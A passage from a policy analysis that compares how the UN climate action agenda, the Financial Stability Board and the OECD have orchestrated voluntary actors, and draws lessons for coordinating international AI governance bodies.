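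The effort became much larger in 2014. In September, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon held a climate summit in New York, where governments, companies and others launched 52 joint initiatives. In December, his office and the secretariat joined Peru and France, the hosts of the 2014 and 2015 COPs, in the Lima–Paris Action Agenda, which gathered 70 more initiatives before the Paris conference. The secretariat held two seats on the agenda's steering committee but left others to convene new initiatives.

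Peru also launched a public register of pledges in Lima, the Non-state Actor Zone for Climate Action (NAZCA), with the secretariat's support. The UN now also calls it the Global Climate Action Portal. Cities, companies and investors enter it through organizations such as the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collect data on their commitments. The register was partly meant to show governments that their own cities and businesses favoured action, in the hope that they would agree to more in Paris. It was also meant to give the UN something to present if the talks failed.

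The talks succeeded, and governments made the arrangement more permanent. They created two High-Level Champions, who serve overlapping two-year terms and work with the secretariat to recruit participants and promote voluntary action. Since 2016, most of this work has come under the Marrakech Partnership for Global Climate Action. The Champions' best-known campaign, Race to Zero, began in 2020 and asks members to commit to net-zero emissions. Bäckstrand and Kuyper (2024), in *The Marrakech Partnership for Global Climate Action*, count 5,235 businesses, 1,049 cities, 1,039 universities, 441 investors and 67 regions among the campaign's members.

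Several bodies therefore share the role of lead organization. The intermediaries are mostly the initiatives themselves, along with city networks and the organizations that supply the register's data. The targets include the companies and cities whose emissions should fall, and the governments the UN hoped to embolden.

It is hard to know how much difference any of this made to governments. *The Evolution of International Environmental Bureaucracies* argues that the secretariat influenced behaviour, but relies on documents and 17 interviews. The paper does not claim that the secretariat substantially altered climate politics. There is much more data on whether the initiatives did what they promised.

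### What the initiatives delivered

*Orchestration and transnational climate governance* (Hale and Roger, 2014) gives one of the early counts of cross-border climate schemes among cities, companies and other non-state groups. States or international organizations had orchestrated nearly a third of them. According to Setzer, Macedo and Rei, this count and two similar ones each found between 60 and 75 schemes, so the orchestrated ones probably numbered 20 to 25. Orchestration was therefore already common before the UN's big push, though the count does not show that it worked. The World Bank and the British government were among the most active orchestrators.

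Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2017), in *Transnational Climate Governance Initiatives*, examined whether 109 schemes were set up to cut emissions. They checked each for a target, an incentive to cut emissions, a baseline to measure cuts against, and a procedure for monitoring and verifying results. About half had none of the four, and fewer than 15% had at least three. A scheme without these features can still be useful, for instance by spreading knowledge, but nobody can tell how much it has reduced emissions.

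Chan, Falkner and colleagues (2016) tested the 52 initiatives from the New York summit more directly in *Effective and geographically balanced?*. They assigned each initiative up to three functions, such as training or raising funds, and then looked for matching outputs. An initiative that promised training should have produced courses or teaching materials. After a little more than a year, 29% had outputs that matched all their main functions and 36% had outputs that matched some. The remaining 35% had produced nothing, or nothing relevant.

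Chan and colleagues considered this encouraging, because 43% of the largely unsteered partnerships from the 2002 summit were still performing poorly after eight years. The comparison is only weak evidence for orchestration, because the two summits were 12 years apart and some of the best performers in 2014 had a head start. Nearly 90% of the energy initiatives had at least some fitting output, but two of them predated the summit and two others belonged to an established international agency for renewable energy. Among initiatives to help people withstand climate change, 71% had produced nothing. Only four of the 14 initiatives that aimed to raise or provide funds had done so.

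The results look worse in a larger sample. *Global Climate Action 2022* (Kuramochi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) examined 601 initiatives from 2013 onwards and found that about 60% had generated no relevant output. Performance had declined since 2019. The pandemic explains some of this, and initiatives may have done the easy things first. But newer initiatives were also less well equipped. Only 25% of the emissions-cutting initiatives that began in 2021 had monitoring arrangements, compared with 51% of older ones.

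Kuramochi and colleagues also classed 85% of the 601 initiatives as active. An initiative could qualify by having a target for 2022 or later, or by showing activity such as annual reports or social media posts. So a large share must have counted as active without producing anything that served their purpose. This is the best evidence of bluewashing in this case, since these initiatives had the prestige of a summit or a UN campaign. It does not prove that anyone intended to deceive. Many organizers probably meant what they announced but never found the staff or money.

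Output is also a weak measure of success, because a training course counts whether or not anyone who takes it goes on to burn less coal. Kuramochi and colleagues could only estimate potential emissions cuts, which they did for 12 initiatives from around the 2021 conference in Glasgow. They compared these cuts with the gap of 15 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year between governments' official plans for 2030 and a path to 1.5°C of warming. The initiatives could close 11 billion tonnes of the gap if every country joined and delivered in full, but only about 5 billion with the countries that had signed. Membership had barely changed in the year after Glasgow.

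*Ten Years of Paris Agreement* (Manimaran, Prasad and Sharma, 2025) assessed 203 initiatives in which national governments were key participants. About 5% had achieved their goals, and 39% reported regularly on their progress. Another 32% gave only sporadic updates, and more than a fifth had stalled or published nothing after the first announcement. Just over half lacked a clearly defined target, and only 28% had a budget.

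They also found that well-organized initiatives made more progress. About 80% of those that achieved their goals had clear targets, while only 14% of the stalled ones had monitoring arrangements. The pattern is plausible, but only about ten of the 203 initiatives (5%) achieved their goals, so the first figure describes around eight initiatives. The link with monitoring follows partly from how progress was defined, because an initiative had to publish regular updates to count as making continuous progress. Serious organizers may also be more likely to set targets and to meet them, in which case requiring other initiatives to set targets would help less than the figures suggest.

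*Ten years of Global Climate Action* (Chan, Glass and colleagues, 2025) reports less gloomy results. Many of the 387 initiatives in its sample now produce more tangible outputs and report more systematically, although overall effectiveness in producing outputs has been flat since 2018. The 2022 study found a decline, and the difference may be due to the samples. Neither result suggests that a decade of orchestration has made the typical initiative much better.

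Recruitment has gone better than progress reporting. According to the UNFCCC's *Yearbook of Global Climate Action 2025*, the register grew from around 18,000 participants and 149 joint initiatives in 2020 to over 43,000 participants and 243 joint initiatives in 2025. Only 49 registered initiatives reported their progress to the register in 2025. The yearbook's new indicators of what initiatives have achieved use self-reported data from 157 of them.

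The way the UN runs this effort probably favours launching initiatives over following up on them. Manimaran and colleagues find that countries holding the COP presidency attract more than one and a half times as many countries to their initiatives as other countries do. But the presidency passes to another country after a year, and the next host wants to announce its own initiatives. The 2023 conference in Dubai alone produced 46 of the 203 initiatives.

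### Strict criteria and voluntary members

The early register had few safeguards. In 2016, *Climate action beyond mitigation and the global North*, an article in the magazine Seminar, warned that without guidelines the register could give "easy UN stamps of approval" to business as usual. Race to Zero was stricter, requiring members to promise net-zero emissions by 2050 at the latest, set an interim target, publish a plan and report each year.

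Critics still doubted many of the promises, and at the Glasgow conference Secretary-General António Guterres announced an expert group to set standards for them. Its report, *Integrity Matters* (2022), proposed standards that many companies would not meet. A company could not claim to be on a path to net zero while investing in new fossil fuel supply, buying cheap carbon credits instead of cutting its own emissions, ignoring the emissions of its suppliers and customers, or lobbying against climate policy. The group also urged governments to turn voluntary standards into regulation, starting with large corporate emitters.

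Such tests are hard to apply to volunteers, and finance is an example. The Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero was an umbrella group for separate alliances of banks, insurers and asset managers, all with ties to Race to Zero. When Race to Zero tightened its criteria on fossil fuels in June 2022, some large American banks objected, partly because they feared that a joint policy against an industry could breach competition law. Race to Zero softened its wording on coal in September. In October the Glasgow alliance stopped requiring its members to work with Race to Zero.

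These concessions did not keep members for long. Vanguard, one of the world's largest asset managers, left in December 2022. Many insurers left in 2023, while Republican state attorneys general in the US were questioning whether their alliance was legal. The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which UNEP's Finance Initiative hosted, between December 2024 and January 2025, as Donald Trump returned to office. The remaining banks voted in April 2025 to drop the requirement to align their business with limiting warming to 1.5°C. HSBC and Barclays left anyway, and the alliance closed in October 2025.

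The banking alliance lost members even after it relaxed its rules, so a trade-off between strict criteria and a large membership explains these later departures less well than it explains the events of 2022. Membership had been good for a bank's reputation, but in parts of the US it became a liability. The UN had no way to compensate banks for that, however lenient the criteria were. Several banks said they would keep their own climate targets, so leaving does not by itself show that a bank changed its lending.

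Some conditions are much easier to meet than a limit on fossil fuel business. Kuramochi and colleagues recommend that conference organizers feature only initiatives that can show progress or the capacity to deliver, for example with dedicated staff, a credible budget and regular reports. This would embarrass the people running empty initiatives while requiring little of serious ones. It would probably have excluded many of the 60% of initiatives with no relevant output. An international body that endorses national AI institutes could likewise require them to publish their test methods long before asking for anything that would hurt a domestic company.

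The UNFCCC's *COP30 Action Agenda Outcomes Report* (2025) states that new initiatives must meet specific criteria to join the official agenda, but it also lists results from groups that had not completed the full process. The Climate High-Level Champions (2026) describe this year's work programme as the first under a five-year implementation plan. It is too early to tell whether the Champions will turn away a prominent applicant.

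### Who gets a say

Most research on these pledges is about effectiveness. Bäckstrand and Kuyper ask whether the arrangement is democratically legitimate, on the principle that people should have some control over decisions that affect their interests. They judge it on participation, on accountability and transparency, and on whether decision-makers justify themselves in open argument with those affected (deliberation).

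Participation has broadened, but most participants still come from the global North, which supplied about 85% of those on the register in 2016 and 79% in 2022. Africa had only about 600 participants in 2022. Accountability is weaker. The Champions have invited written comments on how they should work, but received only about 60 in 2016 and around 40 in each of two later rounds, and people affected by the pledges have no means of sanctioning them. Transparency has improved since 2019, with better tracking on the register. Deliberation happens mostly among established organizations at summits.

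Bäckstrand and Kuyper conclude that democratic legitimacy appears weak, but they do not give a final verdict. They mainly object that the UN consults its intermediaries without checking whether those intermediaries consult anyone else. They want the lead organization to take responsibility for this and withdraw support from intermediaries that ignore the people they affect.

That seems too demanding for a company that only promises to use less electricity. It is more persuasive where a pledge affects people's livelihoods, or where governments use pledges as a reason not to regulate. In a 2025 submission to the UN, three research and advocacy groups, ACHIEVE, BioCAM4 and CAMDA, say that voluntary action cannot replace government-led action and that the initiatives still have little systematic connection with what governments do at home.

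### The climate effort and the five questions

The UN is clearly the focal institution on climate change. Nearly every government belongs to the UNFCCC, and its conferences attract companies and cities that want an audience. But the secretariat shares leadership with the High-Level Champions, the Secretary-General and a COP presidency that changes every year, so no single body is responsible for an initiative after its launch.

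Many intermediaries were willing to help, but fewer were able to. Over half of the initiatives from the 2014 summit had no dedicated staff or secretariat, which the UN could have found out before publicizing them.

The secretariat's support consists almost entirely of recognition through a place on the register, a slot at a conference or a mention in the yearbook. Before the 2026 conference in Antalya, the High Level Champions Team invited local governments to submit their progress towards the presidency's new global targets and offered to showcase it. Recognition was enough to get tens of thousands of participants to sign up, but it could not fund the work they had promised. The WHO needed to offer only recognition because its informal sources were already gathering the reports it needed.

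In principle, the UN can easily withhold recognition, because it can remove a name from a register without anyone's consent. But it has presented growth in numbers as a sign of success, which gives it a reason not to remove anyone. Large members can also threaten to leave first, as the finance alliances showed.

Most initiatives required little of their members, and the arrangement broke down over the costly demands. A bank that stops financing new oil fields loses business to its competitors, and American banks also faced hostile state officials. The expert group called for regulation, which would bind those competitors too.

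## The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates finance ministries, central banks, regulators and the international bodies that write financial standards. This makes it the closest structural precedent for a body that would coordinate national AI institutes and standards bodies. The FSB has no legal powers, but many of the rules on capital and derivatives that banks must follow, including banks that left the net-zero alliances, began as its recommendations. But its national members can turn those recommendations into binding rules at home, and it takes its mandate from the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies.

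### Why the G20 turned a forum into a board

In February 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, the G7 group of rich countries set up the Financial Stability Forum to bring regulators together. It had few staff and little formal structure. The *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013* (New Rules for Global Finance, 2013) judged that the Forum had played a very low-key role until 2007 despite an ambitious mandate. After the global financial crisis struck, G20 leaders used their London summit in April 2009 to re-establish the Forum as the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with more members and a stronger mandate.

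Governments could have created a world financial organization with powers like those of the World Trade Organization, or given more authority to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *Orchestration by design* (Viola 2015) argues that the crisis made governments want better regulation, but that they disagreed too much about its content to give anyone hard authority over it. The IMF had also lost standing through its handling of the Asian crisis. By working through the G20, the large economies could steer the whole field without giving up any power.

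The G20 has no charter, permanent staff or budget, so it "calls upon" other bodies to do the work. In Viola's account, the G20 is the lead organization and the Board is one of its intermediaries. But the Board also enlists other organizations and divides tasks among them, so in practice it is also a lead organization, one level below the G20.

The Board's member list, last amended in 2018, has 24 countries and territories, the EU, four international institutions such as the IMF and the World Bank, and six bodies of standard-setters and central bankers. Larger economies and financial centres get more seats, but all decisions require consensus. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, hosts and funds the secretariat in Basel. The secretariat has only a few dozen staff, so the Board relies heavily on its members' experts.

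The Board's decisions are not binding. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The articles of association that the FSB (2013) adopted a few months later also let members withdraw from any activity that conflicts with their own laws or policies. Central bank governors could hardly have joined on stricter terms, since they cannot commit their parliaments to pass a law.

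### The Board's tools

The Board's members begin by agreeing on priorities. They look for weaknesses in the financial system and decide which national authorities or standard-setters should deal with them. The standard-setters report to the Board on their work, though the charter protects their independence. Where no existing body covers a problem, the Board can write the standard itself. It did this for bankers' pay, which many people blamed for encouraging reckless lending. G20 leaders endorsed its principles in April 2009 and a more detailed set of standards that September.

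The Board also keeps a compendium of financial standards and marks as key those that countries should normally implement first. This is a modest help to finance ministries with small staffs, which cannot work on everything at once. Members commit to implementing international standards and undergoing peer reviews.

Some peer reviews examine a single country, while others compare members on one topic. JD Supra's *FSB 2026 Work Programme* lists a review of the public funds available to support failing banks. Reviewers can draw on assessments by the IMF and the World Bank, so they do not have to rely only on what a government says about itself.

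Since 2011, the Board has monitored the G20's reforms and reported on them publicly under a common framework. The framework's priorities have included bank capital, derivatives, pay and plans for winding up failing banks.

Finally, the Board reports to the G20. In August 2026, its chair warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly correction. *The Financial Stability Board* (2013), a Harvard commentary, describes connecting technical regulators with finance ministers as a main purpose of the Board. Through this connection, regulators can regularly tell ministers which reforms are late. A bad report from the Board embarrasses governments, which can change the law, whereas the UN climate register can embarrass a company that has broken a promise.

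### Derivatives reporting, from mandate to national law

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a bond or a commodity. Before the crisis, banks mostly traded derivatives directly with each other, and no international system kept track of who owed what to whom. At the end of 2019, outstanding contracts had a face value of $559 trillion.

At their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, G20 leaders agreed that firms should report over-the-counter derivatives trades to central databases called trade repositories. *Regime complexity and managing financial data streams* (Quaglia and Spendzharova, 2022) uses public documents and confidential interviews to trace how this agreement was carried out. The US passed a law requiring reporting in 2010, and the EU did so in 2012. But governments had agreed only that firms should report, and international standard-setters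 did no work on common rules for several years. Countries set up their own repositories and required data in different formats, so no regulator could combine the data into a picture of the whole market.

In 2012, two standard-setters proposed principles that covered the whole problem, but these had little effect. The Board, which the G20 had asked to take the lead, then chose to separate the easier parts from the harder ones rather than keep pushing for a complete package, knowing that the harder parts might never get done.

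The easiest part was a set of common codes. The Board published 15 principles and 35 recommendations for a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies each firm in a trade, and G20 leaders endorsed its plan in June 2012. ISO, a general standards body outside finance, wrote the standard. The Board set up a non-profit foundation to run the system, under a committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions. By the end of 2018, over 1.2 million entities in more than 200 countries had a code. The Board and the standard-setters also agreed on codes for products and individual transactions.

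There was only partial agreement on the other data that firms must report. In 2018, the standard-setters issued more than 100 pages of guidance, but national regulators could still choose which items to require.

The attempt to share data across borders mostly failed. Each government wanted access to foreign repositories without opening its own. The US law of 2010 required foreign regulators to promise to compensate for certain legal costs before they could see American data. The EU responded by requiring an agreement on mutual access. As late as 2018, China had no legal means of giving foreign authorities access to its data. At their 2016 summit in Hangzhou, G20 leaders had repeated their commitment to remove such barriers, but two years later the Board found that only about half of the G20 jurisdictions had taken steps to do so.

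More organizations worked on the codes than on data sharing, yet the codes succeeded. Quaglia and Spendzharova conclude that the number of bodies involved matters less than how far governments disagree. That is encouraging for AI governance, which involves many bodies. The case also shows a drawback of doing the easy parts first, because a government that already has the codes it wanted has less reason to make concessions on data. The study measures how precise the standards are and how many organizations they cover, but not whether regulators are now better at spotting a crisis.

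A lead organization for AI could probably get national institutes to agree on a common format for incident reports in much the same way. Getting them to exchange confidential findings about their own countries' models would be more like the attempt to share trading data.

### How much of this is orchestration?

The division of labour among standard-setters fits the theory well. The Board could not order ISO to write a code, but ISO was willing and had the relevant experience. The existing standard-setters also wanted to protect their roles, so they had a reason to cooperate. Using them was cheaper and quicker than building a new derivatives agency.

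Peer review fits less well because no intermediary is involved. Members review each other directly and by agreement, which is collaboration in the theory's terms. The final step, in which a national regulator makes a bank report its trades, is ordinary law. Firms had some reason of their own to want common codes, but the standard-setters overestimated in their 2012 report how much firms would do without official pressure. Since 2018, investment firms in the EU have had to obtain a client's code before making trades that they must report. Much of the growth in codes is therefore probably due to regulation.

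The G20's backing seems to have mattered a great deal. The Forum had a similar purpose and achieved little, although it also had fewer members and a weaker mandate. After the crisis receded, finance took up less of the G20's agenda, and implementation has slowed too. The FSB (2026) acknowledges this in its annual report for 2025 and says that countries have not yet implemented the reforms fully, consistently and on time. The slowdown may be partly because governments tend to leave the hardest reforms until last. Progress also varies by subject. Most jurisdictions now have basic arrangements for winding up a failing financial firm, according to PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report*.

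The G20 has less influence over private standard-setters. In 2009, its leaders asked the bodies that write international and American accounting standards to agree on a single set by June 2011. Both sent respectful progress reports, which Viola interprets as a sign that they took the request seriously. But the leaders had to extend the deadline repeatedly, and the US still has its own standards.

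Market discipline is easier to see at the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publicly lists countries with poor controls, and banks then tend to do less business there, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes. A poor peer review from the Board has no such obvious effect. Without G20 pressure and national law, the Board might well have ended up much like its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum.

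### The countries outside

Most countries are not members of the Board. Non-members can comment on its work through six regional groups, but only members make decisions. Helleiner (2010) identified legitimacy as one of the new body's main challenges, both among non-members and within member countries.

Viola argues that the G20's small membership makes agreement easier partly because it excludes states that might want stricter regulation or more development aid. The G20's decisions still affect those states through bodies with far more members, such as the IMF. She also worries that orchestration lets powerful governments avoid the most difficult problems while appearing to deal with them, a concern similar to the charge of bluewashing.

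A smaller group can act faster, and the G20 had to act fast in 2009. But the need for speed is a weaker reason for the Board's narrow membership now, more than 15 years later. An AI body made up of the countries with leading developers would face the same complaint, because the models it judged safe enough would affect people everywhere.

### Proposals for an AI stability board

In November 2026, the Board published 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI (Hodge, 2026, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*). Some people have proposed a similar body for AI as a whole.

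The best-known proposal comes from the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection. *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) calls for "technoprudentialism", by which governments would look for and contain risks to the whole system without stifling innovation, as financial authorities try to do. It proposes a scientific panel, an arrangement to prevent a US-China arms race, and a "Geotechnology Stability Board".

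The proposed board would pool expertise from national regulators and standard-setters to prevent or respond to AI crises. It would also deal directly with the largest AI companies, much as financial authorities watch the banks whose failure could bring down others. These functions are reasonably close to the FSB's. Unlike the FSB, however, the board would have the authority to take down an extremely dangerous model that someone had uploaded, or to direct national authorities to do so.

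The FSB has no such power. A body that could direct national authorities would be using hierarchy, and it would need authority that governments have refused to grant in finance. Bremmer and Suleyman also want states to keep a final veto over policy decisions, but they do not explain what would happen if a state used its veto to protect a model. It is also unclear whether a takedown would work. They note that Meta's Llama-1 model leaked within days of its release and that governments can do little to stop trained models from spreading. Even if an order got a model removed from the main websites, people would still have the copies they had already made.

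The Carnegie Endowment paper draws on a less ambitious part of the FSB's work. It suggests that an AI assessment body should scan for emerging dangers and warn governments, as the FSB does in finance. It considers a crisis-response mechanism more feasible in the short term than an inspection agency, and notes that a UN advisory body had also cited the FSB's approach as a promising model. An assessment body of this kind would not require anyone to hand over new powers, but it would need information from AI companies. The FSB gets much of its information through members who can legally demand it from banks.

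Central banks and financial regulators had decades of experience and legal powers when the G20 enlisted them. This condition is the least well met in AI governance. National AI institutes are new, and most of them test models with the developers' cooperation. Even if their directors agreed on a safety standard, few could make a developer follow it. Standards bodies are in a better position, and ISO has already taken on a task from a lead organization in finance.

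AI has also had no crisis comparable to the 2008 financial crisis. The Forum's first eight years suggest that a stability board for AI would be weak as long as governments are not alarmed. Creating a weak board in advance could still be worthwhile, since the G20 was able to build on the Forum when it quickly needed a stronger body.

The governments in the FSB all wanted to avoid another collapse, because a banking failure in one country could quickly ruin banks in others. Countries also share some AI risks, such as a model helping terrorists make a biological weapon. But Bremmer and Suleyman believe that the US and China both see AI as a contest that one side will win. Both countries are members of the FSB, and even there neither has given the other unconditional access to its trading data.

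### The five questions in finance

The G20 made the Board the focal body. No organization clearly led on derivatives before the crisis, and the other standard-setters already had seats on the Board, so they had little reason to challenge it. An AI stability board without similar political backing would have to compete for that position.

The Board's intermediaries were willing and unusually able. Most had technical staff, experience of working together and direct contact with the regulators who would apply their standards. Where an intermediary was missing, as with the firm codes, the Board created one.

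The Financial Stability Board's support is mostly ideational. It can give a standard-setter a clear task and the prospect of G20 endorsement. Sometimes it can offer something more valuable, as when it named the Derivatives Service Bureau the only issuer of product codes.

The Board can decline to give a body a role in the first place, but it has little control over established bodies that would carry on without its approval. It has even less control over governments. Members adopt reports by consensus, so a large member can probably soften criticism of itself. The Board also needs to keep both the US and China as members.

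The intermediaries did not have to bear serious losses. The costs of reform fell on banks, and national regulators had the legal power to impose them. But data sharing required governments themselves to give up some control over sensitive information, and about half of them had not acted nine years after the Pittsburgh summit.

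## The OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brings together 38 mostly rich democracies to compare their policies and agree on better ones. It cannot regulate AI companies, and G20 leaders have never backed its AI work with the kind of pressure that helped turn the FSB's recommendations into law. Yet European and American legislators have drawn on its definition of AI, the G20 took its AI principles from the OECD's, and the G7 chose the OECD to monitor a code of conduct for AI developers. It has a better claim than most existing bodies to be a lead organization for AI policy, though there is much less evidence that it has changed what developers do.

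### From an expert group to the G20

The OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018, its digital policy committee, which consists of officials from member governments, agreed to set up an expert group. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, campaign groups and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's conclusions into a draft by March, and ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the 36 member countries at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

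The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI. They cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. Another five recommendations are for governments, and include investing in research and preparing workers for change. The OECD can adopt Decisions that bind every member except those that abstain, but for AI it chose a Recommendation, which is not binding and only creates an expectation that governments will do their best to follow it.

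In June 2019, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. China and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD, so this took the principles well beyond the countries that wrote them. In 2021, the political scientist Lewin Schmitt called this a major achievement for the OECD. He took a November 2020 speech by Xi Jinping as a sign that China had fully accepted the principles, but expected China to interpret AI ethics in its own way. The principles leave plenty of room for interpretation because they contain no required tests, risk thresholds or deadlines, which probably also made them easy to accept.

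In May 2024, ministers updated the OECD Recommendation, adding material on misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability and asking for mechanisms to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that threaten undue harm. The OECD's own review that year concluded that the Recommendation was a useful reference for national policymaking. This self-assessment is weak evidence, but national laws provide some better evidence.

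### A definition for legislators to copy

A law on AI has to define what it applies to. In 2019, the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This definition did not fit systems that generate text or images well, and it was not clear that people had defined all of these systems' objectives. In November 2023, the OECD dropped the requirement that humans define the objectives, added "content" to the list of outputs, and specified that a system infers from its input how to produce its outputs.

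The EU's AI Act, a binding law, defines AI in terms based on the OECD's definition but not identical to it, according to the law firm White & Case. Canada proposed a similar but shorter definition. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook on definitions of AI, also places the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and Colorado's AI Act in the OECD's "lineage". Aspen Digital finds that nearly all legal definitions come from four such families, although legislators copy another of the four, from an American defence law, verbatim more often than the OECD's.

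The OECD's influence on legal vocabulary is far from complete, and borrowing a definition commits a legislature to very little. The EU can use the OECD's definition in a law that imposes extensive duties on developers, while another government can use nearly the same words in a law that mainly funds research. The FSB had a similar experience with derivatives, where governments agreed on common codes much more readily than on sharing data. Common definitions still save companies some trouble, and governments that mean different things by "AI system" or "AI incident" will struggle to compare their findings.

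### The Global Partnership on AI

In 2018, Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the UN's scientific panel on climate change. It was meant to be a single source for analysis of AI policy. At the 2019 G7 summit in Biarritz, every member government except the US supported it.

Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) gives the fullest account of what followed. Canada and France saw the panel partly as a check on America's free-market approach to AI, and the Trump administration worried that the panel would lead to regulation. The US eventually joined, partly to shape the organization and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. It wanted the OECD to host the secretariat and the panel to be based on the OECD principles. It also disliked the panel's association with climate change, so the panel became the Global Partnership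 on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). GPAI began work in June 2020 with 15 founding members.

Canada and France wanted an independent institution under their own leadership and designed GPAI accordingly. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the expert working groups, while the OECD supplied the secretariat. Other members had little influence over the substantive work and felt little ownership of it.

The design also made GPAI hard to fund. Governments can pay an international organization fairly easily, but find it nearly impossible to fund a centre that belongs to another government. The founders had also attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. GPAI never had a dependable budget, and its staff turned over frequently.

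GPAI's members also disagreed about its purpose. Many of the experts expected to recommend policy. The US and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere, such as at the OECD, and that GPAI should produce practical tools for carrying it out. The experts grew frustrated and produced little of use. Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network was working on a definition of AI and ways to classify AI systems and track incidents, and experts who wanted their work to matter increasingly took it there.

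GPAI grew from 15 members to 29 in four years. In July 2024, it merged with the OECD's AI work. The combined body kept the GPAI name and had 44 member countries, including India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. According to OECD records, Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46.

Brookings drew lessons for the UN, which was then considering new AI institutions. It advised the UN to convene existing networks instead of routing work through channels it controls, and to repurpose an existing body before creating a new one. It said any new body would need a precise mandate and at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Brookings also argued that broad membership should not be the only goal, because an organization can add members later.

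The advice on money and mandates is convincing, since GPAI had neither a stable budget nor an agreed purpose. The case for using existing bodies is weaker. GPAI suffered partly because powerful members reserved policymaking for the OECD and other forums, so its failure does not show that a new body would fail if governments wanted it to make policy. Adding members later has also only partly worked. GPAI became more diverse, but China never joined, and the US joined partly to isolate China.

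### What the OECD can offer

Since 2020, the OECD has run an online AI Policy Observatory. Its database covers more than 2,200 policy initiatives from over 88 jurisdictions and organizations, about twice as many initiatives as in 2024. Governments vet the entries. Officials drafting a national strategy can use the database to see what others have tried, which helps small ministries that could not do the research themselves.

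A working party of national officials directs the OECD's AI work, with advice from a network of experts. Governments nominate many of the experts, as do formal groups that represent business, trade unions, campaigners and internet engineers. Together with GPAI's experts, they now number more than 500. The OECD also keeps a catalogue of over 1,000 tools and methods for making AI more trustworthy. It developed the catalogue with partners including the US standards agency and the European Commission.

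The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to collect reports of actual or potential harm from news media around the world. It resembles the network that scanned the news for the WHO, but the WHO then asked health authorities whether a rumour was true. Because the OECD's monitor relies on published news, it is unlikely to reveal a failure that a company has kept quiet. A separate OECD framework gives governments a common format for incident reports. The format would be more useful if governments required companies to file these reports.

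Nearly all of this is ideational support, apart from the data. Most of it goes directly to governments, which makes it closer to collaboration than to orchestration. In the clearest case of orchestration, the G7 is the lead organization and the OECD is the intermediary.

### The Hiroshima reports

At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, G7 leaders launched a process to deal with generative AI. By December it had produced a voluntary code of conduct that lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as identifying risks, reporting publicly and helping users recognize AI-generated content. In 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies applied the code. The OECD consulted companies and campaign groups, ran a pilot and launched a reporting framework in February 2025.

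The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. The questions covered how an organization identifies and tests for risks, secures its systems, documents what they can do, assigns responsibility for incidents, labels AI-generated content, invests in safety research, and tries to benefit society. Companies could answer at any length, about either one model or the whole company.

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and another 35 by the end of November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years. Many of the other organizations are not leading developers, and one is a Korean preparatory school. Ten of the 35 reports from 2026 came from French organizations, none of which had reported the year before. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of a new version of the framework in May. Host countries of the UN's climate conferences are also unusually good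 at recruiting.

At that launch, according to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organizations had pledged to report under the new version. Six months later, fewer than half of them had a report on the OECD's list. Those without one included Amazon and SoftBank, which had both reported in 2025, and the French developer Mistral AI. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so some may simply be late.

The OECD has no penalty for companies that do not report, though they forgo some recognition. The OECD publishes submissions without reviewing or verifying them, and it states that recognition under the scheme does not certify that a company follows the code.

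The OECD's own analysis covered the first 20 reports. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole, and some developers of highly capable models had set thresholds at which extra safeguards apply. Few companies had adopted technical means of marking AI-generated content. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several said that preparing a report had improved communication between their engineers, lawyers and executives. The companies strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalize honesty. They may be right, but if the reports aren't compared, a company gains little from having better practices than its competitors.

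Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, were more critical. They read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the field and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, one focused on a particular model and the rest mixed the two, so readers could seldom make direct comparisons. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave results, and often did not distinguish current practices from plans. Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller ones and linked to their own published policies instead. Fewer than half of the 17 organizations that had helped the OECD develop the framework submitted a report.

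Many questions in the earlier version asked whether a company did something but not how, which invited vague answers. Version 2.0 is more structured and has separate questions for those who develop models, build applications or use them. But according to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, this version still does not ask companies which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk.

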